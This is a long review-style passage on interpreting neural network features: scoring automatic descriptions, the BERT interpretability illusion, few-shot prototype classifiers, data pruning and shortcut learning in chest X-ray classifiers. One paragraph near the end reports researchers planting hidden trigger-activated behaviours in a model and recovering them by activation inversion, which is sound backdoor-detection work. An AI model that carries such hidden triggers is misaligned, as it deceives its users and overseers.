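
A language model then uses the description to make predictions about other passages. In *detection*, it decides whether each passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature activates on the marked tokens. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both. In *simulation*, an older method, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with Llama 70B as the scorer, simulation costs about $3,600 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection. This is one reason researchers often run simulation on only a few passages per feature, many of them among those that activate it most strongly.

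People also wrote descriptions for about 100 features. Their descriptions scored about the same as Llama 70B's on fuzzing (a median of 0.75 against 0.76) and detection (0.74 for both), but higher on simulation (0.36 against 0.29).

### The interpretability illusion

A description can also fail because the examples come from an unrepresentative dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's top-activating examples could suggest one clear concept in one dataset and a quite different one in another.

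They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, using four collections of sentences: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences, and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT adds a special marker to each sentence, and they used the 768 numbers that the final layer produces for this marker as the sentence's embedding. Each number is one neuron's activation.

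In the Quora dataset, the strongest examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they were sentences about historical events, each starting with a date. In the novels, they were sentences in which a character took out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the pattern in it.

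To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random neuron, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction (a mixture of all the neurons with random weights), and others contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how they were chosen.

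| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron stands for one concept, because almost any way of ranking the sentences would produce a pattern.

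Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, though this figure may be rough. The paper says it covers 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate datasets also add up to 25, with only five for Quora. If each of those 25 is one set of sentences, the annotators saw at most five neurons in all four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that the datasets occupy such different regions of BERT's internal space that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its embedding. The sentences with the strongest activations in each dataset therefore come from different regions, even when their activations are similar.

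BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours and tend to share a topic, whether or not the direction has anything to do with it. As evidence, the researchers compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they hadn't (0.010). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both values are so low that it only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the patterns arise *primarily* from these local clusters.

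The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so a few patterns hold generally, while most are specific to one dataset.

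A varied collection of text should reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that it may avoid the illusion because its examples come from the Pile, a large mixture of text sources, and each set includes examples from at least two of those sources. It concedes that a neuron might still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text. The choice of text also determines which features anyone can describe. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of one large autoencoder's features were never active in their sample of web text, compared with 1% when they used the Pile.

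### Error rates of automatic descriptions

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Roughly 1,700 of the descriptions, the best 0.6%, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked a random 300 of these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

To find descriptions that were too broad, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the sentences activated the neuron. To find descriptions that were too narrow, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether each string fitted the description. They removed wrong and ambiguous test sentences by hand.

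The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. So about a third of the strings that fitted a description left the neuron inactive, and half of the strings that activated the neuron didn't fit its description. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. The descriptions might do better if only strong activations counted.

A neuron that GPT-4 had described as "days of the week" shows both faults. It was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it often stayed inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Its activity seems to depend on the preceding word, which would be easy to miss if the strongest examples all mentioned days in phrases like "on Wednesday". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active when the researchers replaced the adjectives with opposites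 such as "major" and "drastic". Most of the strings that the descriptions missed, however, had no clear connection with those descriptions but formed coherent concepts of their own, which suggests that the neurons respond to several things.

These descriptions had high simulation scores because each score used only ten texts, the five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that five random texts include one is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never affect the score. The chance of missing a rare subgroup is calculated the same way. Among the 300 descriptions, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so it did not help identify the accurate ones, although all the simulation scores were between 0.8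 and 1, a narrow range.

### The strongest examples or the whole range?

An obvious remedy is to include examples with weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 passages for more than 500 features. They tested each description on 100 passages where the feature was inactive and 100 where it was active, with equal numbers of active passages from each tenth of the activation range. The table gives median scores. The embedding score measures how well the similarity between the description's embedding and the passage's embedding separates active passages from inactive ones.

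| Passages used for the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each band of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Another feature's description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling across the activation range raised the fuzzing score by four points and the detection score by two, but lowered the embedding score by two. These changes are small compared with the differences between features. With descriptions written from the most strongly activating passages, the middle half of the detection scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

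The similar averages partly hide opposite errors. Descriptions written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weaker activations. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect, which had a detection score of 0.74. Passages from the whole range added related words such as "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89. From the wider sample, the language model wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, little better than guessing.

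The trade-off also appears in image models. For *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), paid raters checked 1,000 descriptions that five methods had produced for 100 neurons in each of two networks. The paper reports that looking only at highly activating inputs leads to overly specific descriptions that don't cover the weaker activations.

Variety among strong examples matters too. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a chosen feature, much as an optimiser generates a prototype image. They had Claude Sonnet 5 describe each of 512 features of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, from either 16 generated texts or the 16 passages that activated it most in a collection of real text.

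| Examples used for the description | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strongest real passages | 70.8% | 91.2% | 81.0% |
| 16 generated texts | 37.5% | 98.6% | 68.0% |

Descriptions based on generated texts were much narrower than those based on real passages. For a feature that responds to reports of scientific findings, nearly all the generated texts contained a statement that an analysis had identified dozens of known compounds, and the description repeated this pattern. The real passages led to a more general description about discoveries, with a detection score of 0.88 instead of 0.62. Picking the 16 most varied of 64 generated texts raised the average score by only about one point. The comparison somewhat favours the real passages, because they contained almost twice as much text and the test passages were also real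 text. Even descriptions based on real passages missed 63% of the weakest activations, as one would expect when the examples come from the top of the activation range.

These tests contain as many active as inactive passages, which makes broad descriptions look more accurate than they would be in ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active in less than 0.1% of text. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the passages accepted by a description with the upper row's figures would be active, compared with 2.6% for the lower row. Half of the inactive test passages were near misses, which are rarer in ordinary text, so the real precision should be higher. Still, the narrow description may be better for searching a large archive for a feature, though anyone who wants to know everything that activates the feature needs the broad one.

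Scores for individual features are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole procedure with different random draws of active examples and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. This share, the intraclass correlation, is 1 if each feature always keeps its score, and the paper treats values below 0.5 as poor. For detection it was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in another, and for simulation it was about zero in both. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance.

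Average scores were steadier, with the mean detection score in the smaller model varying only from 0.66 to 0.69 across four collections of text. The average differences that Paulo and colleagues found are therefore better evidence than their individual cases, such as the buffer and food features, which might have been described differently if other examples had been drawn.

### Other remedies

Replacing neurons with features improved scores far more than changing the selection of examples. In the same tests by Paulo and colleagues, features of Gemma 2 9B had median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Its neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active ones at each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap on detection was about 30 points. An autoencoder with random weights scored only 0.55 and 0.54, so the improvement doesn't come only from having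 few active features at a time. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that many neurons respond to several concepts, which one short description can't cover.

More examples help up to a point. Using 40 passages instead of 10 raised detection from 0.71 to 0.74, but using 60 gave no further improvement.

Counterexamples can reveal that a description is too broad. Random inactive passages are an easy test, because they seldom resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues therefore propose testing a description on passages that activate a similar feature but not the one in question, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so with up to 50 such passages per feature. Neither paper measures how much a description improves if its writer sees the counterexamples before writing it, although Huang and colleagues' pairs of opposites suggest that this could help.

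Another check is to change a neuron's activation and see how the model's output changes. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the activations of supposedly relevant neurons with their values from the same sentence about another place. If the descriptions were right about what the model uses, its answer should have changed to the other place's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations actually tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the weak result isn't simply due to neurons being unimportant. The researchers found no task where changing one neuron was enough to produce the expected change in the answer.

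Some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma output words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features, they amplify the feature and let a language model describe the words whose probability rises most. Their score for a description $z$ is

$$S = \mathbb E[\log p(z\mid \text{altered text})] - \mathbb E[\log p(z\mid \text{normal text})]$$

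where $p$ is the probability that another language model gives the description after reading what Gemma wrote. The score is high if amplifying the feature makes the description a much better fit. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher scores on this measure, so it can recover some features that examples alone leave unexplained.

### Current practice

Recent papers differ in how much they rely on the strongest examples. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) had GPT-4o describe each feature from its eight strongest contexts, then scored the description on four of the strongest and four random ones, which can't reveal whether it misses weaker activations. *FADE* (2025) samples from the 1,000 strongest texts to avoid outliers, but these are still only the top 0.001% of its dataset. *Language Models Can Explain Visual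 Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing approach for image models as showing the images with the highest activations. By contrast, *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the range.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, continues to study such features. The May 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* includes work on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour. A feature's strongest examples don't reveal whether it will. In the June issue, Anthropic calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a version that averages over turns of a conversation. The company asks readers to treat these reports as preliminary.

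De Schamphelaere and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, also use strong examples to identify what an unknown direction inside a model represents. They built directions for 334 known concepts and had a language model pick the right concept for each from ten options. It picked correctly for 96% of the directions when shown eight generated texts, and for 61% when shown the eight real passages that activated the direction most. The generated texts did well here, despite giving narrow descriptions of features, because choosing among ten concepts doesn't require knowing each concept's exact boundaries.

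The same researchers tried to expose hidden behaviours that they had planted in a model. In 32 cases, a trigger such as "Norway" made the model produce an unrelated set of words. They fed the internal direction that carried this output to their text generator, and 85% of the generated texts contained at least one of the hidden words. In the 16 cases where they also searched real text, only 2% of the passages that activated the direction most strongly did. These rates are upper limits, because the researchers tried each direction and its opposite and kept the better result. The method was less successful at finding the triggers. The trigger word appeared in 69% of texts, but none of the texts contained the trigger when it was a three-digit code.

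## Classifiers trained on few or uniform examples

A network trained on a few pictures of a class faces the same risks as a viewer who generalises from them. Five varied pictures per class can be enough for it to tell most pairs of classes apart. But if the pictures share a background or a colour, the network may learn that feature instead of the class, and more pictures of the same kind won't correct it.

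### Classifying by the mean of a few examples

One can add a class to a trained image network without changing its weights by averaging the embeddings of $m$ example pictures and using the result as the class's prototype. The network then assigns each new picture to the class with the nearest prototype. When $m$ is small, the prototype may lie well away from the mean embedding of the whole class.

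In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) tested the nearest-prototype rule on a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. They measured how well the rule separated each pair of 1,000 other classes, such as coatis and numbats. It was right 92.0% of the time with one example per class and 98.6% with five. On raw pixels, or on the embeddings of an untrained network, the rule scored only about 50% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%. So a few examples are enough only because the network has already learned useful features from a very large number of other pictures.

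An accuracy of 98.6% on pairs is also less impressive if the classifier must choose among many classes at once. With 1,000 classes, each picture has 999 wrong prototypes, and each of them has on average a 1.4% chance of being closer to the picture than the right one, so an average picture has about 14 wrong prototypes that are closer. Since errors concentrate on similar classes, many pictures would have none and others would have dozens.

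The researchers also made prototypes from the class names, by converting each name into a vector and aligning these vectors with the network's embeddings. On this task, these prototypes were right 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than prototypes each made from one picture.

### What determines the error

The theory extends the earlier two-class formula, in which the error depended on the distance $D$ between the class means and the spread $\sigma$ along the line joining them. Two more quantities matter when the prototypes come from a few examples. One is the overall size of a class, $R$, where $R^2$ is the average squared distance of its examples from their mean. The other is the effective number of dimensions $k$ in which the class varies. If $v_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, then

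$$R^2 = \sum_i v_i \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

A class that varies equally in 35 directions has $k = 35$, and one that varies almost entirely in a single direction has $k$ close to 1. With the smaller terms left out, the rate at which examples of class $a$ end up in class $b$ is

$$P(a\to b) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D^2 + (R_b^2 - R_a^2)/m}{2\sqrt{D^2\sigma_a^2 + D^2\sigma_b^2/m + R_a^4/(k_a m)}}\right)$$

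As $m$ grows, every term divided by $m$ approaches zero, and the formula approaches the earlier one, $\Phi(-D/2\sigma_a)$. More examples therefore can't reduce the error below the level set by distance and spread. A classifier that uses the shape of each class as well as its mean can sometimes do better.

Suppose, for example, that both classes have $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, and that their means are 0.8 apart. Sorscher and colleagues estimated an average $k$ of about 35 for classes in their network and about 12 in recordings from macaque visual cortex.

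| Examples per class | Error with 35 dimensions | Error with 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In this example, the two class means are closer to each other than a typical picture is to its own class mean, yet the classifier makes few errors. A viewer who saw how much the pictures in each class vary would probably expect many more errors.

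High dimension helps because it makes a new example's distance to the prototype more predictable. Suppose the five training robins happen to be unusually dark, so the robin prototype is too dark. This error matters for a new robin only if that robin also differs from the average in brightness. When robins vary in many independent ways, a new robin's differences from the average are less likely to match or oppose those of the five training pictures.

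In *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, Kishida calculates when this source of error stops being the main one. In the example above, with 35 dimensions, the spread of the new pictures matters more than the chance peculiarities of the training pictures after about two examples per class. With 12 dimensions, this takes about six. In Kishida's simulations, the formula worked well with few examples but overestimated the error with many.

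### A wide class loses out

The term $R_b^2 - R_a^2$ makes the errors asymmetric. A prototype averaged from a few examples tends to be farther from the true class mean when the class is varied than when it is uniform. The varied class's prototype is therefore farther from most new pictures, including those of its own class.

If $R_b^2$ is 0.5 instead of 1 and the rest of the 35-dimensional example is unchanged, a classifier trained on five examples per class assigns 3.7% of the wider class to the narrower one, but only 0.3% of the narrower class to the wider one. With unlimited examples both rates would be 0.4%, so the asymmetry comes entirely from having few examples. The earlier theory section described a different asymmetry, which came from unequal spreads along the line between the means and would remain with any number of examples.

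The effect can be much larger with real classes. Given one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the network correctly classified 87% of gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. Sorscher and colleagues found similar asymmetries with other simple rules, such as assigning a picture to the class of the nearest training example.

That nearest-example rule also made more errors overall than the nearest-prototype rule when there were few examples. According to the theory, the number of examples it needs to match the prototype rule grows exponentially with the dimension. A method that finds the boundary with the widest gap to the training examples did about as well as the prototype rule with up to eight examples per class, and better with more.

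### How well the theory predicts errors

To test the formula, Sorscher and colleagues estimated the distance, size, dimension and spread for each pair of new classes and compared the predicted and measured errors. They plotted the error in distinguishing a class such as "laughing gull" from each of the 999 others, and the points lay close to the predicted curve. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) reports a good match for one, two and five examples.

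In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, another group (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) tested the theory on brain activity, using scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. They sorted the photographs into 12 broad categories, such as food and sport, and the formula predicted the five-example error for each pair of categories very accurately. This is good evidence that the theory doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one network.

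But no one could make these predictions from five pictures. St-Yves and colleagues estimated the quantities in the formula from 580 activity patterns per category. Someone with that many labelled pictures of each class would normally train on them and measure the errors directly. The theory is more useful for explaining why some pairs are hard to learn and in which direction the errors go. It assumes that new pictures come from the same population as the pictures used to estimate the spread.

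### Typical or atypical examples?

The formula assumes that the training examples are chosen at random. If a trainer can select them instead, the best selection depends on how many examples are available. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied *data pruning*, which means ranking the training examples by difficulty and discarding some before training.

In a simple model, a "teacher" with known weights labels random inputs, and a "student" is trained to learn the same weights. Inputs far from the teacher's decision boundary are easy, and those close to it are hard. When the original collection was large compared with the number of weights, training on only the hardest examples gave lower error than training on the same number chosen at random. When the collection was small, the hardest examples gave higher error than a random selection, and the easiest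 gave lower error. The same reversal occurred with a ResNet-18 trained on parts of CIFAR-10.

Their explanation is that easy examples show roughly where a class lies, while hard ones show its exact boundary. A classifier trained on little data hasn't learned the rough outline and will fit the oddities of the hard examples. A classifier trained on a lot of data gains little from another easy example, such as a typical robin.

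Sorscher and colleagues measured the difficulty of each ImageNet image as the distance from its embedding to the nearest prototype. Their prototypes were the centres of clusters that an algorithm had found without using labels. Among the black swans, the easiest images were nearly identical and the hardest were unusual. A network trained without the 20% of images closest to their prototypes was about as accurate as one trained on all the images. So in a large collection, a network can best do without the images that a prototype display would show first.

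Selecting examples by difficulty has its own drawbacks. All the difficulty measures tested on ImageNet made the classes more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy, so some of the balance had to be restored by hand. The ranking must also be accurate. In the simple model, when the direction used for ranking was 10 degrees away from the teacher's, pruning a large collection below 24% of its original size brought no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that selecting examples by such scores is unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains.

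### Newer results on choosing examples

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves that the best strategy for training a linear classifier can be to keep only the $2N$ hardest examples, where each input has $N$ numbers and the total number of examples, $P$, is far larger. For a common training method, the error then shrinks in proportion to $N/P$ instead of $\sqrt{N/P}$. With 40 numbers per input and 40,000 examples, the trainer would keep 80 examples. $N/P$ would be 0.1% and $\sqrt{N/P}$ would be 3.2%, though the actual errors also depend on constant factors.

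The result depends on which 80 examples are chosen. It assumes correct labels and a ranking based on the true decision boundary, so whoever selects the examples must already know the rule that the classifier is supposed to learn. When examples are scarce compared with $N$, Dohmatob finds that it is best to keep only the easiest ones if the ranking is very accurate, and to keep every example if it isn't.

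*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) shows that the best choice of examples also depends on label quality. When data is plentiful and the ranking is accurate, hard examples are best if the labels are right, but easy ones are best if the labels come from a poor source. This makes sense because a poor labeller makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, where the hard examples are.

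They also tested the idea on ImageNet, using a network to label pictures and rank them by difficulty. Keeping the easy examples worked better when they had trained this network on 160,000 pictures, but keeping the hard ones worked better when they had trained it on 1.2 million. The experiment supports the theory, but it can't show whether the amount of data or the accuracy of the labels caused the switch, because the larger training set also made the labelling network better.

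The same paper interprets published results on language models that learned to solve mathematics problems from worked examples. All the models started from Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024.

| Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| 114,000 | 50.2% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% |
| 1,000, selected from the 59,000 | 56.7% |

The 1,000 selected examples were clearly useful, but they may not have been better than the 59,000. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is a single problem. On the hardest AIME questions, more examples generally helped, with scores of 28.4% for 1,000 examples, 52.1% for 10,000 and 64.9% for a million. However, a set of 114,000 scored only 47.9%, so the choice of examples clearly matters as well as the number.

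Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by treating the original model as a good source of answers for ordinary problems but a poor one for the hardest. This is plausible, but the training sets came from different projects and differed in more than size. The results are also only indirect evidence about classifiers, because they concern solving problems rather than inferring a classification rule.

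### How a shared feature becomes the rule

Suppose every robin in the training set is on a lawn and every brambling is in snow. The embedding has two numbers, one for plumage (1 for robins, −1 for bramblings) and one for background (3 for lawns, −3 for snow). The prototypes are then (1, 3) for robin and (−1, −3) for brambling.

A robin in snow has the embedding (1, −3), which is 6 from the robin prototype and only 2 from the brambling prototype, so the classifier labels it a brambling. It labels every robin in snow a brambling and every brambling on a lawn a robin, but it classifies all robins on lawns and bramblings in snow correctly. A test set from the same source as the training pictures would contain only the combinations it gets right.

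More training pictures of the same kind would not move the prototypes. A few exceptions would not help much either. The nearest-prototype rule would classify robins in snow correctly only if more than 44% of the training robins were in snow and the same share of bramblings were on lawns. A classifier that adjusts its weights to fit every training picture could need far fewer exceptions, because plumage alone separates the classes perfectly. But without any exceptions, nothing in the training data favours plumage over background.

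### An experiment with colours and shapes

Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in a controlled experiment, reported in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*. They generated pictures of three to ten objects, each a sphere, cube or cylinder, and trained a transformer on 75,000 of these pictures to fill in missing words in descriptions such as "small red rubber [?]".

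The training pictures included spheres of every colour, but no cubes in some colours and no cylinders in others. If red cylinders are missing, for example, any red object that isn't a sphere must be a cube, so the network can get the right answer from the colour without learning to tell cubes from cylinders.

When the training pictures contained eight colours, the network named the shape of cubes and cylinders almost perfectly for familiar combinations of shape and colour. For new combinations, its accuracy fell by 99 percentage points, to about zero. Guessing among the three shapes would have given 33%, so the network must have relied on something that led it to the wrong answer almost every time, rather than simply failing to learn.

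Accuracy on new combinations fell slightly when the classifier was trained on more of these eight-colour pictures. But it rose by almost 90 points when Del Río and colleagues made the pictures more varied, increasing the number of colours in steps from 8 to 216 while keeping the number of pictures the same. Even a quarter of the 216-colour pictures gave much better results on new combinations than all 75,000 of the eight-colour ones.

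Their explanation is that memorising which shape goes with each of 216 colours is harder than learning to recognise shapes. The extra colours didn't add any of the missing combinations, so variety can help even when it doesn't include direct counterexamples. Randomly changing the hue of the training pictures, which weakens the link between colour and shape, also helped, but by at most 15 points.

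Limiting each training picture to three colours raised accuracy at naming shapes in new combinations by up to 14.8 points, but lowered accuracy at naming colours by up to 14.3 points. Changing the training data to discourage a network from relying on a feature can therefore make it worse at recognising that feature, which matters if the feature is sometimes useful.

This is strong evidence about cause and effect because the researchers chose which combinations the network saw and repeated each run three times. It is weaker evidence about photographs, where features are less tidy and nobody has a complete list of the cues that separate two classes.

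### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Medical images provide evidence from real use, but without that control. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American sources.

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
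| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The *AUC* measures a network's performance as the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

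The large difference in pneumonia rates offers an obvious shortcut. A classifier that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image would achieve an AUC of 0.861, because more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the source of an X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia network could easily have used this shortcut.

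To test whether the network actually used the cue it could detect, the researchers also changed the training data. They drew samples from the NIH and Mount Sinai in which pneumonia was either equally common at both or ten times as common at one of them. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those two sources. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on new images from the two sources but not on those from Indiana.

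This is the most convincing part of the study, because mainly the rates changed. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain because only about 38 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the Indiana AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

### COVID-19 and other chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe this as a nearly ideal situation for learning shortcuts. A classifier can use any difference between the collections, such as the style of the letters marking the left and right sides of the body, to separate the two classes without any information about the lungs.

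Researchers found that networks trained this way seemed accurate but failed on images from new hospitals. Using methods that show which parts of an image affect a network's answer, they found that the networks relied on features other than signs of disease.

They also warn that good results at a new hospital don't prove that a network relies on signs of the disease, because the same shortcut may work there. For example, staff in many hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A network that recognises portable machines could therefore rank patients fairly well in these hospitals, but it would be of little use for deciding which bedridden patients have COVID-19.

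Researchers can check a collection of images for some shortcuts before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks, called detectives, that each respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. Neither was a shortcut in three collections assembled by medical professionals, two of which covered several institutions. But each detective tests only the property it was built for, so a collection that passes these two tests may still contain other shortcuts.

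Adding images from another source can also create a shortcut. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) found that adding images from a second scanner led to shortcut learning in classifiers trained on PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, even though the clinical expert they consulted named the scanner as the main source of variety in practice. This can happen if one scanner is used more often for sick patients. Similarly, combining images from two hospitals with different pneumonia rates makes the hospital a useful cue.

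These X-ray results seem to conflict with the benefit of more colours in the experiment with cubes and cylinders, but the added variety relates to the classes differently. Two scanners are easy to tell apart, and a network can quickly learn which one goes with disease, whereas 216 colours are hard to memorise. A trainer who adds a scanner should therefore check that both scanners have similar shares of sick and healthy patients. Sourget and colleagues found that common measures of image variety correlated little with the AUC, as one would expect if variety can either remove a shortcut or add one.

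### Why a drop in accuracy is hard to explain

A network can do worse at a new hospital for several reasons. It may have been trained on too few examples, with none of a rare form of pneumonia, for instance. The new patients may have milder or different illnesses, which would make even a sound rule less accurate. Or the network may have learned a spurious cue that no longer works. Comparing accuracy at the two hospitals usually can't show which of these reasons applies, and more than one may.

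The problem can also occur within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The first set covered 9,860 patients from February 2020 to February 2021. The second covered 5,893 patients and continued until January 2022, by which time the virus, the treatments and the patients' immunity had changed. A cue specific to the earlier period could also have caused the drop.

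To investigate the drop, Shenouda and colleagues retrained the network on the second set. They also split the first set into training and test patients in 200 different ways, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of training patients. If 0.76 were near the top of the 200 scores, part of the drop would be due to a lucky original split.

Researchers can test each explanation with a different experiment. Training on random subsets of different sizes from the original hospital shows whether more examples of the same kind would help. Comparing patients of similar age and severity at both hospitals shows how much of the drop comes from differences between the patients. To test whether the network uses a particular cue, researchers can alter only that cue in an X-ray, for instance by replacing the letters in the corner, and see whether its answer changes. Fröhlich and colleagues did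 the same with the leaves of maples and oaks.
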